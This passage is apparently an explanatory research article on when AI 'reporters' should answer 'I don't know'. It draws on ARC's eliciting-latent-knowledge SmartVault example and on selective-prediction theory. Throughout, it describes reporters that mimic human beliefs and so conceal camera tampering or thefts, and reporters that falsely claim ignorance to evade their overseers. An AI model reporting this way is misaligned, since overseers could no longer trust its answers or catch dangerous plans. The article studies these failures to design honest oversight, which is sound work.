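# Abstention and "I don't know" answers from truthful AI reporters

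## What a truthful AI reporter is and what "I don't know" can mean

A truthful AI reporter is an AI component that developers train to tell people what an AI system knows, for example whether a plan the system has proposed would cause harm. Its overseers are the people who question it and decide whether the plan goes ahead. Sometimes the best answer it can give is "I don't know". Researchers call this abstention, meaning that the system gives no answer to the question asked. When ordinary software abstains, its users can usually look up the right answer afterwards. Overseers ask a reporter about things they cannot see for themselves, so they have trouble telling whether "I don't know" reflects real ignorance, a badly worded question, or a refusal.

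The idea of a reporter comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including what humans cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), using the example of an imaginary building.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault guards a diamond. An AI operates its sensors and actuators because they combine in too many ways for the owner to control by hand. One part of that AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would show next. A planner searches over many action sequences for one whose predicted footage shows the diamond on its pedestal and looks good to a human. But some sequences produce such footage by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with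 the camera. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, but a human who watches the footage sees nothing wrong.

Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train it only on cases where humans are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters do equally well on those cases. A direct translator answers from the predictor's representation of the world. For example, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, while humans think in categories like "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator would then find the diamond's coordinates and pick the category that fits. A human simulator instead answers with what a human would believe after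 watching the same footage. The two reporters agree wherever the human would be right, and disagree when a plan is good enough to make the footage mislead the human.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest reporter, even when all the feedback in training is correct, unless the training method has another way to choose among equally capable systems. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) extends the worry beyond vaults by applying the same pair of concepts to language models.

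ARC aims for "narrow" elicitation, in which a reporter only has to answer questions that already mean something to the human and whose answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. This includes "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" but not "How good are the consequences of this plan?" The reporter may also leave out events so foreign that the human has no way to ask about them. But it must distinguish the ordinary explanation of the footage (the diamond sat there and the camera recorded it) from explanations in which someone did extra work to make the footage look ordinary.

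ARC counts a system as successful if it never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. ARC does not formally define "know" and relies on clear cases. Under this test, a reporter fails if it answers "I don't know" when the predictor represents the theft, because "no" is a better answer.

### Truthful, honest and informative

*Truthful AI* (2021), which proposes standards for the statements AI systems make, defines a system as truthful if, for every statement S, it states S only if S is true. It defines a system as honest if it states S only if it believes S. A system with mistaken beliefs can therefore be honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy and repeats their call when they get it wrong. A reporter's beliefs come in degrees, so here honesty means that its statements match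 its credences, which are the probabilities it assigns to answers being true. A statement is informative if it helps the listener decide.

*Truthful AI* points out that a machine that never states anything meets both logical definitions, and the standard it proposes almost always leaves a system free to stay silent. The paper therefore says developers should also aim for systems that state true things when asked. Unlike silence, "I don't know" is a statement by the system about itself, and it can be false. If a reporter has 97% credence that the diamond is gone and answers "I don't know", it has told its overseers something untrue. They will struggle to catch it, because without reliable tools for looking inside the system they have only indirect evidence of what it believes.

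Friedl and colleagues adopt a definition of honesty under which an honest answer names the value that the system thinks most probable. This definition doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer. If the reporter's credences are 40% for the vault, 35% for the robber's pack and 25% for abroad, the honest answer is "in the vault". An overseer who heard only that would be badly misled, even though the answer meets the definition.

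The authors acknowledge that they made a choice here. Someone who asks where the diamond is could want a best guess, the reporter's credence for each place, or to know whether the reporter believes the diamond is in any particular place. If the answer is a quantity, they could also want its expected value. "I don't know" is a good reply to someone who wants to know whether the reporter has a belief, but a bad one to someone who asked for a best guess. Some disputes about when a reporter should abstain are probably disputes about which of these the overseer wanted.

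### Five things the answer can mean

The most familiar meaning of "I don't know" is that the evidence is insufficient. Say a plan cuts the vault's lights for ten seconds, and afterwards the camera shows a diamond that could be the original or a good copy. A weight sensor under the pedestal might show which it is.

"I don't know" can reflect a lack of evidence on the human's part even when the predictor has enough. Christiano and colleagues describe a plan in which repeated access to one location in memory looks innocent but is meant to corrupt the camera. The predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. The human notices the memory access but misses its purpose, and gives each outcome a 1% chance. If the camera then shows the diamond in place, the human's estimates make a safe diamond and a tampered camera equally likely, while the predictor's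 make tampering about 98% likely. A human simulator might well answer "I don't know", which would accurately report the human's state of mind but hide a near-certain theft.

"I don't know" can also mean that the outcome is a matter of chance. If a plan ties the vault's lock to a random-number generator, so that the door opens on half of all runs, no extra sensor will help predict whether it will open. The overseer can accept the odds or change the plan. Whether an outcome counts as chance depends on the model in use. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which seems random until someone knows the coin's full physical state and can predict how it will land. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers use the split between chance and ignorance to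 express more concepts than two categories can cover.

ARC's use of "chance" is looser still. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the reporter's explanation, since humans have no better model of why Bob picked 7. They concede that narrow elicitation therefore cannot distinguish noise in the environment from a clever plan that works for reasons humans don't understand. An overseer who hears "it was chance" should not rule out such a plan. How the reporter describes uncertainty might also change how overseers judge the same odds, since Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2016) found that people give more extreme probabilities for events they regard as knowable than for events they regard as random.

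Sometimes the fault is in the question. Imagine that a thief replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with fresh carbon over many years. Is the diamond still there? The predictor could have every atom right and the question would still have no clear answer. ARC's own example is a strawberry that an AI builds from scratch and puts on a plate. Nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so the reporter need not say whether this is really one. It should still be able to say whether the thing came off a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and so on back to some plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. An overseer who gets "your question is ambiguous" can therefore keep asking about causes, where the answers are much clearer. (ARC also argues that if it has become ambiguous whether people are safe, something has already gone wrong.)

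A reporter can fail to notice that a question is ambiguous. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the number of correct answers a question has from the number a particular model can find, and reports that larger models tend to find more of them. A weak reporter may therefore confidently answer a question that a stronger one would ask to have clarified. A reporter that can recognise ambiguity may still answer without asking for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it. When simply given questions, however, they typically answered more than 95% of the time, and 80–95% of responses contained neither a refusal nor a request for clarification.

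Other answers involve concepts that humans don't have. Suppose a robber turns back at the vault door, and the predictor's explanation involves physics that no human has worked out. If asked what stopped the robber, the reporter can say that it was something beyond human understanding, and ARC would accept this. Whether the diamond is on the pedestal is still a fair question, and the reporter can answer it plainly.

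Concepts can also fail to match in the other direction. In ARC's miasma case, the overseers think that bad air causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party and miasma is the humans' only explanation for such clusters, the reporter should say that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern they have in mind. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say that there was no miasma. ARC admits that the boundaries here are fuzzy, and would not fault a proposed solution over a miasma question. I think the example shows that a reporter can often translate even a mistaken concept, so it should rarely have to answer "you have no word for it".

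Finally, the reporter may have an answer and be able to express it, but decline to. Declining may be right if a visitor without clearance asks where the diamond is, but the reporter can do so openly. Developers sometimes train models to decline by claiming not to know instead. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), on making language models forget chosen material, reproduces more than twenty stock "I don't know" replies, including "That hasn't been included in my training data." That reply is false if the model did train on the material. If a reporter withholds from its own overseers an answer that its credence would support, while appearing not to have one, it is evading.

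Existing tests of language models categorize abstention differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any response that avoids a direct answer as abstention and groups its questions into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. These scenarios mostly describe problems with the question. A false premise hardly calls for "I don't know". If nobody took the diamond, the answer to "Who stole it?" is that nobody did. The benchmark excludes refusals based on policy or safety, and it has no scenario for missing human concepts.

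Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, ask instead why a particular model cannot answer. They had 18 models attribute each abstention to a defect in the question or to the model's own limits, because the first calls for clarification and the second for a search or some other tool. The models were much better at spotting defective questions than at recognising their own limits. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0% on the first task and 29.0% on the second (both are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms). On reasoning problems, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before answering scored 0.0% at recognising its limits, while the version that does not scored 84.8%, with nearly the same accuracy. Newer models have since replaced these, but the result is a reason not to trust a reporter's explanation of its own "I don't know" without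 checking it.

### "No", 50% and "I don't know"

"No, the diamond is not there" is a claim about the vault that the overseer can act on, whereas abstaining makes no such claim. Philosophers disagree about the state of mind behind abstaining. On one view, which *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) defends against an objection, belief is a credence of 1, disbelief is a credence of 0, and suspending judgment is any precise credence in between. The philosopher Jane Friedman had objected that in some cases a person must have a credence of 0 and may still suspend judgment. On her account, as Ferrari and Incurvati describe it, suspended judgment is a distinct attitude that can't be defined as a mere lack of belief and disbelief. On the first view, a reporter with a credence of even 99.9% would count as suspending judgment. But overseers would want an answer long before the reporter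 was certain, so someone has to choose a confidence threshold below which it abstains.

A credence of 50% is also a definite claim. A reporter with no idea which of three places holds the diamond might give each a probability of one third. If one of those places is the vault, it should then answer "33%" when the overseer asks whether the diamond is there. *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) attributes an excess of 50% answers in surveys to respondents who use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know, rather than to give a probability. A reporter that learned from human answers could pick up the same habit.

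The number also doesn't show where the doubt comes from. A reporter would give 50% for the lock on a random-number generator, and also for a lock that either always opens or never does if it had no idea which. The overseer could settle the second case with a single trial, but would learn nothing new about the first from one. Researchers also disagree about how much ignorance the second case involves. According to *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), it is extreme when measured by how far the remaining hypotheses disagree, but small when measured by how many remain.

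A reporter that always stated a credence would mostly not need to abstain because of missing evidence or chance. "60% that it is in the vault" is honest and tells the overseer more than "I don't know" does. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 participants in which readers told low probabilities from high ones better with numbers than with words alone, and were less prone to the fifty-fifty confusion. ARC's most detailed example already uses probabilities this way. It is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and its direct translator answers every question by adding up the probability of all the histories in which the object is in the place the human asked about.

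Credences make training harder because a single outcome can't settle which credence was better. Christiano and colleagues ask whether, if the diamond stayed put, saying 10% was unambiguously worse than saying 90%. They avoid this problem by having the predictor draw one possible world at a time and the reporter answer for that world alone. If the reporter answers "yes" in 600 of a thousand worlds, the credence is 60%.

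The same procedure also shows where credences don't help. When the uncertainty comes from missing evidence or chance, the sampled worlds differ, but in each one the diamond is either on the pedestal or not. In a world where the thief swapped the atoms, however, "Is the diamond still there?" has no clear answer even though every fact is settled. A percentage would suggest that the reporter was unsure of a fact, when the problem is that the question is indefinite. The same applies to a cause that humans have no concept of. In these cases, even a reporter with a credence for everything else has to say that it cannot answer the question as asked, and preferably explain why.

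## The reject option and selective prediction

When a question is clear and overseers want a plain "safe" or "unsafe", someone has to decide how confident the reporter must be before it answers. Statisticians call the freedom to withhold a prediction the reject option. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace it to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, as a reporter does when it labels plans "safe" or "unsafe".

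### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs *d*. Let *p* be the probability that the reporter's best answer is right. If it answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. If it abstains, it pays *d* for certain. Answering is cheaper when 1 − *p* is smaller than *d*, which gives Chow's rule:

answer if *p* ≥ 1 − *d*; otherwise abstain.

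If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the reporter should answer when it is at least 90% confident. With only two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the reporter should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to language models partway through a problem. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed amount in between. The model stops as soon as its estimated chance of success falls below that amount. A small network estimates this chance from the model's internal activations. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16% right when it had to answer everything. When the same model abstained on 90% of the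 problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for other ways of choosing which problems to skip.

### When the two mistakes cost different amounts

Telling overseers that a dangerous plan is safe is usually much worse than telling them that a safe plan is dangerous. Suppose a false "safe" has a loss of 100, a false "unsafe" has a loss of 5 and abstaining has a loss of 2. If *q* is the probability that the plan is dangerous, the expected loss is 100*q* for answering "safe" and 5(1 − *q*) for answering "unsafe".

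Answering "safe" has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 100*q* is less than 2, which means the probability of danger, *q*, is below 2%. Answering "unsafe" has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 5(1 − *q*) is less than 2, which means *q* is above 60%. Between 2% and 60%, the reporter should abstain.

| Probability of danger | Cost of "safe" | Cost of "unsafe" | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest |
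|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | 2 | "safe" |
| 10% | 10 | 4.5 | 2 | abstain |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 2 | abstain |
| 80% | 80 | 1 | 2 | "unsafe" |

The reporter therefore needs 98% confidence to say "safe" but only 60% to say "unsafe".

Raising the penalty for abstaining pushes the reporter towards false alarms. If the penalty rises from 2 to 3, the reporter minimises its expected penalty by saying "unsafe" whenever the probability of danger is above 40%. At 45%, it would dishonestly call a plan unsafe while thinking it more likely to be safe. If the penalty is above about 4.8, the reporter never abstains and switches straight from "safe" to "unsafe" when the probability of danger passes 4.8%. Overseers can avoid this conflict between honesty and minimising the expected penalty by asking for the reporter's credence and applying the penalties themselves.

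Having no penalty for abstaining causes the opposite problem. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a system that checks scientific claims. They assume a larger penalty for wrongly supporting a claim than for wrongly refuting one, and no penalty for abstaining. With those penalties alone, a system could avoid all penalties by abstaining on every claim, so they also control the share of claims it must either support or refute.

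Chow's rule also relies on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. In the example above, these errors matter most near the 2% threshold. If the reporter gives a group of plans a 1% chance of being dangerous but 5% of them are, each "safe" answer has an average loss of 5, compared with 2 for abstaining.

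### Coverage and selective risk

People often can't quantify how bad an error is compared with an abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of weighing an autopilot's error against handing the car back to its driver. They prefer to describe a system by how often it answers and how often those answers are wrong.

A selective classifier is a pair of functions. The function *f* gives an answer to every question *x*, and the function *g* decides whether to release it:

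(*f*, *g*)(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) = 1, and "don't know" if *g*(*x*) = 0.

Usually *g* compares a confidence score with a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those questions:

coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) · *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)]

Here E means the average over the kind of questions the system will receive, *y* is the true answer, and ℓ is the loss, often 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Selective risk is undefined for a system that never answers, because the denominator is zero.

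Lowering the threshold step by step traces a risk-coverage curve. The table shows ten invented predictions, sorted from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk of a system that answers that question and all those above it.

| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | yes | 30% | 0% |
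| 0.92 | no | 40% | 25% |
| 0.88 | yes | 50% | 20% |
| 0.81 | yes | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.74 | yes | 70% | 14.3% |
| 0.66 | no | 80% | 25% |
| 0.58 | yes | 90% | 22.2% |
| 0.52 | no | 100% | 30% |

Plotted with the risk rounded to the nearest 5%, the curve looks like this:

```
Selective risk
30% |                                               *
25% |                 *                   *
20% |                      *                   *
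15% |                           *    *
10% |
 5% |
 0% |  *    *    *
    +--------------------------------------------------
      10   20   30   40   50   60   70   80   90  100
                        Coverage (%)
```

If the scores had ranked the answers perfectly, the three errors would have come last and the risk would have stayed at zero up to 70% coverage. With uninformative scores, the risk would have been around 30% on average at every level of coverage.

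The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence in the table would leave it unchanged. But a reporter that followed Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.1 would then never answer, because the rule requires a confidence of at least 0.9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) accordingly separates three operations: learning a more informative score, calibrating it to match how often answers are correct, and applying a threshold to it.

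### A price, a cap or a floor

Developers can assign a loss to abstention, as Chow did, and minimise the total expected loss. Alternatively, they can cap selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a floor on coverage and minimise selective risk.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three lead to the same kind of strategy when the true probabilities are known. For each question, the system works out the expected loss of its best answer, then answers if that loss is below a threshold and abstains if it is above. In the safety example, the expected loss is the smaller of 100*q* and 5(1 − *q*), so a single threshold of 2 produces both the 2% and the 60% limits.

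When the expected loss exactly equals the threshold, the system may have to choose at random between answering and abstaining. Suppose it is certain to be right on 50 questions and has a 20% chance of error on each of another 50. Under a 5% cap on the error rate among its answers, it can answer all of the easy questions but only about 17 of the hard ones, and it can pick those at random because they are equally risky. If abstention carries a fixed penalty instead, the system never needs to choose at random, because answering and abstaining have the same expected loss at the threshold.

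The three approaches set different thresholds, and the difference is large for a reporter on safety. With a fixed penalty for abstaining, the threshold equals the penalty. With a cap on the error rate, the threshold can be far above the cap, because the cap applies only to the average. Suppose a reporter has a 1% chance of error on 90 questions and a 40% chance on ten others. If it answers all 100, its average error rate is 4.9%, which satisfies a 5% cap. Overseers who set that cap might not expect ten of the answers to each have a 40% chance of being wrong. Adding easy questions would let the reporter answer even more hard ones. With a penalty of 0.05 for abstaining, it would abstain on all ten, regardless of the other questions. The penalty therefore protects overseers better on any single dangerous plan, provided they can trust the reporter's probabilities.

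A floor on coverage can force the reporter to answer questions on which it has almost no information, but it is easy to apply. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method, which is to rank the confidence scores on a held-out set of questions and set the threshold at the percentile that gives the required coverage, such as the 20th percentile for 80% coverage. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, whereas enforcing a cap on risk does.

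### Never being wrong

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked how much a system could answer while guaranteeing that it never makes a mistake. They studied the noise-free case, in which one rule from a known set of candidates gives the correct label for every input. The system keeps every candidate that fits all the training examples. It answers a new question only if all the remaining candidates agree, and abstains otherwise. The true rule is always among those that remain, so the system's answers are always correct.

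They also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee can answer more questions. If a system answers a question on which two remaining candidate rules disagree, the rule it contradicts could be the true one.

For a finite set of candidates, the strategy does not abstain very often once it has enough examples. With *m* training examples and |*F*| candidates, and at least as many possible inputs as candidates, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

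coverage ≥ 1 − (|*F*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

With 100 candidates, 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the system answers at least 92.8% of questions. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so a million candidates would take nearly ten million examples for the same guarantee.

With infinitely many candidates, the guarantee can disappear. In an example from El-Yaniv and Wiener, the points lie on two facing arcs and the candidates are all the straight lines that could separate them. However many labelled points the system is given, the lines that still fit them give conflicting labels to practically every new point, so coverage is zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener recovered useful guarantees for more favourable distributions, such as a finite mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

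The direct translator and the human simulator both fit the training data, so a reporter that followed this strategy would abstain wherever they disagreed, including every case in which the footage fools a human. But the strategy is safe only if the direct translator is among the candidates and the training labels contain no mistakes. A large neural network can also represent very many rules, and if enough of them fit the training data, the reporter will abstain on nearly everything.

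### Guarantees from a calibration set

Developers of most systems accept some errors and try to limit them. Selective risk is an average over questions the system has not yet received, so developers estimate it on a calibration set of questions with known answers that they kept out of training. For a given threshold, they count how many of these questions the system would answer and how many of those answers would be wrong.

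The observed error rate could be low by luck, so they calculate an upper bound on the true rate. If a system makes no errors on *n* answers, the bound *b* solves (1 − *b*)ⁿ = δ, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With δ = 5%, it takes 149 error-free answers to show that the true rate is below 2%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. A similar binomial formula covers cases with some errors.

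These figures apply to one threshold chosen in advance. If developers try many thresholds and keep the best, that threshold is more likely to look good by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv dealt with this by using a binary search, which tries only about 13 thresholds on 5,000 examples, and by dividing δ among those thresholds. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With a cap of 1% and a δ of 0.1%, their classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a cap of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong.

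Researchers now apply the same idea to language models. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, sample ten answers to each question and measure how much they differ in meaning. The method then picks the disagreement threshold that allows the most answers while keeping the upper bound on the error rate below a chosen cap. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B got 8.8% of questions wrong when it answered all of them. With a cap of 5% and the exact binomial bound, it answered 62% of questions and got 4.0% of those wrong.

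Sometimes the method finds no acceptable threshold. With Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, this happened for the 5% cap in 99 of 100 random splits of the TriviaQA data. The method then reports that the target is "unattainable", so overseers know they need a better model, a better score, more data or a looser cap.

Dong and Shinnou's proof requires developers to fix a list of thresholds in advance and divide δ among them. Their practical algorithm instead scans every score in the calibration set and uses the full δ each time. They justify this by saying that selective risk is nearly monotonic, meaning that it moves in one direction as the threshold changes. The ten invented predictions show how that assumption can fail. Their selective risk is within a 15% cap at 30% coverage, above it from 40% to 60%, and within it again at 70%. Each additional right answer lowers the risk and each wrong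 one raises it, so the curve can cross the cap several times.

The choice of threshold can then depend on a single example. With all ten predictions, the lowest threshold that meets the 15% cap is 0.74. If the correct answer with that score had been missing from the calibration set, the threshold would have jumped to 0.95. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proved a guarantee that weakens as these jumps get larger. The jumps tend to be small when the scores rank answers well, and large when the running error rate stays near the cap.

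Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, gave an exact counterexample to a recent method that picks the largest threshold that looks acceptable on the calibration data. That method can exceed its risk target even when the calibration questions and later questions come from the same distribution. The paper's own method starts from a cautious threshold that separate data have shown to be safe with some margin. It then lets the threshold rise past a limited number of calibration answers, few enough that the margin covers the added risk even if they are all wrong.

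The limit can be tight. If the cap is 5% and the cautious threshold is known to give 60% coverage with a 2% error rate, then by one of the paper's formulas, a calibration set of 1,000 questions allows the threshold to rise past at most 18 more answers. The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets developers might have drawn, so the error rate at the threshold they end up with can still exceed the cap. An overseer who plans to use one reporter with one threshold for a long time should prefer a guarantee about that threshold, like the one Geifman and El-Yaniv gave.

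### Ambiguous and unfamiliar questions

Lenders and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, where a system abstains because a mistake is likely, from novelty rejection, where it abstains because the input is unlike its training data. A reporter should abstain for ambiguity when dim footage could show either the diamond or a copy. It should abstain for novelty when a plan uses a machine absent from its training data, even if it is confident about the outcome.

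Chow's rule deals only with ambiguity, because it takes the reporter's probabilities as given. In *Deep Gamblers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran a small experiment with unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network to separate two overlapping clusters of points, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and at test time added a third cluster, centred at (5, −5). When the network abstained according to how evenly it spread its probabilities, it rejected the points between the two training clusters first, and rejected the new cluster only after it had rejected most of the data.

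Liu and colleagues then trained the network with an extra output for abstaining. They modelled training on a gambler who can bet on an outcome or keep the money, and this network rejected the new cluster about as early as the points on the boundary. The experiment was fairly easy for both methods, because the centre of the new cluster is equally far from the two training clusters. Even a perfect model of those two clusters would have given it a 50% probability of belonging to each. If the new cluster had been at (5, 5), that model would have assigned it to the first cluster with near certainty. The system would then have needed a separate check for whether the input was familiar, because better probabilities for the familiar categories would not have helped.

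The two kinds of rejection also require different responses. More evidence about the case can resolve an ambiguity, but an unfamiliar plan may require new training data or an expert who knows that kind of machine.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these methods work best when confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. With a binomial bound and properly chosen thresholds, a poor ranking mostly reduces coverage, because the system must abstain more often to stay under the cap. In the approach that Angelopoulos analysed, it weakens the guarantee. A reporter that is most confident when it is wrong would leave overseers with very few usable answers under any method.

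The calibration questions must also come from the same distribution as the questions the reporter will face in use. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) sets a strict version of this condition for a system that checks mathematical answers. Its guarantee covers the whole pipeline, from generating candidate answers to selecting one. Developers have to freeze every part before calibration, and recalibrate if they update the model afterwards. The condition is harder to meet for a reporter like the one in the SmartVault, because the planner searches for plans whose footage looks good, and these may be quite unlike the plans in the calibration set.

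Finally, someone has to label the calibration answers as right or wrong, which is easy for trivia and photographs. To certify with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of a reporter's "safe" verdicts are false, overseers would need to independently confirm at least 149 such verdicts. But they want a reporter mainly for plans they don't understand, and they can't confirm verdicts about those plans themselves.

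## Training a reporter to abstain when nobody can check its answers

Overseers can label plans for training and calibration only if they understand them. Christiano and colleagues suggest collecting such cases by letting a weak AI operate the vault, so that even its attempts at tampering are obvious. Developers could measure coverage and selective risk very precisely on these cases, but a direct translator and a human simulator would get the same figures. The two reporters abstain in different cases only when the plans become harder to follow.

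### How a human simulator abstains

Suppose a plan opens a cooling vent, and harmless fog covers the camera lens for the rest of the recording. The predictor tracks the diamond throughout, but a human sees only a grey blur. In another plan, a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a recording of the untouched vault. The table shows how the two reporters would answer "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" in these cases and in two easy ones.

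| What happened | Footage | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | clear, diamond visible | "yes" | "yes" |
| Clumsy theft | thief visible | "no" | "no" |
| Harmless fog | blurred | "I don't know" | "yes" |
| Hidden theft | clear, diamond visible | "yes" | "no" |

The human simulator's "I don't know" shows only that the footage would confuse a human. Overseers who treated that answer as a warning would investigate the fog but approve the theft.

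A stricter confidence threshold would not fix this. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a 2022 review of proposed solutions, compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where it has been stolen and a hacked camera shows identical footage. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so a threshold strict enough to make it abstain on the hidden theft would also make it abstain on the safe vault.

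Better tampering can also make a human simulator abstain less. The same review describes an imagined robber who puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the vault with the diamond in it. The robber gets faster with each attempt, and on the tenth the screen goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator reports the diamond missing on the first nine attempts and present on the tenth. If it could abstain, it would probably do so on the last few attempts before the tenth, when a human might notice a flicker without knowing what it was. Discarding every plan that got a "no" or an "I don't know" would leave the safe plans and the best-hidden thefts.

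Whether a human simulator ever says "I don't know" depends on what developers do with the cases that puzzled their labellers. If they leave those cases out of training, the reporter is never rewarded for abstaining. The Alignment Research Center describes a modified human simulator that assumes the human will be confident enough to label the case and picks its answer accordingly. Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that saves computation by saying the diamond is in the room as soon as it finds that a human is unlikely to be very confident the diamond is gone. That reporter would say the diamond is there in the fogged footage even if the fog hid a theft.

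Developers could instead keep the puzzling cases and label them "I don't know", but then they would mark the direct translator wrong whenever the predictor had information that the labeller lacked. If 500 of 10,000 training cases were like the fogged lens, the direct translator would have a 5% error rate and the human simulator would have none, so training would favour the human simulator.

### The forgiving loss

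Christiano and colleagues propose a more forgiving loss, which penalises an answer only when a human is confident that it is wrong. The training procedure generates an alternative A′ to each answer A, then gives A a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than A′ and 0 otherwise. They aim to stop arbitrary features of human answers from giving the human simulator an advantage.

The next table shows the loss for each answer, assuming the human thinks A′ is the best answer and considers "I don't know" clearly worse than a correct answer.

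| Case | Human's view | "yes" | "no" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened | sure it is there | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clumsy theft | sure it is gone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless fog | unsure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden theft | wrongly sure it is there | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the fog case, the loss no longer penalises the direct translator for knowing more than the human. But it also doesn't penalise a reporter for abstaining, even if the reporter knows the answer. Such a reporter fails ARC's own test of success, and the loss can't detect the failure because it relies on a human who doesn't know the answer. How the reporter behaves on these questions then depends on which of several solutions with equal loss the training method favours.

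On questions where the human is sure of the answer, the loss in the table penalizes "I don't know" as much as an error, so by Chow's rule the reporter should always guess. If the human instead held that "I don't know" is never unambiguously worse than a correct answer, because it makes no false claim about the vault, abstention would carry no penalty, and a reporter could get a perfect score by abstaining on everything. Developers could avoid both extremes by setting a smaller penalty, such as 0.1, for abstaining whenever the human knows the answer. That would teach the reporter when to abstain on easy questions, but there would still be no penalty for abstaining on the questions that puzzle humans.

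The hidden theft is the most damaging row, because the direct translator gets a loss of 1 for telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues want to keep such cases out of the training data almost entirely. They suggest that with a billion training examples, the error rate might have to be around one in a billion. One of their proposals is to train an AI critic to point out how a human's answer might be wrong. A good critic would make the human unsure about the hidden theft, and the direct translator could then say "no" without a penalty.

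They accept that the human will often make no judgement, as long as enough confident cases remain. This is a problem for abstention, because each time the critic raises a doubt, the reporter can answer "I don't know" without penalty. They also concede that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be able to make a human doubt anything. A critic that did so would leave developers with no labels.

### The impossibility theorem and an extra answer

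Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss subtle faults in code designed to hide them. The AI could learn to identify correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict, and the training data fit both equally well.

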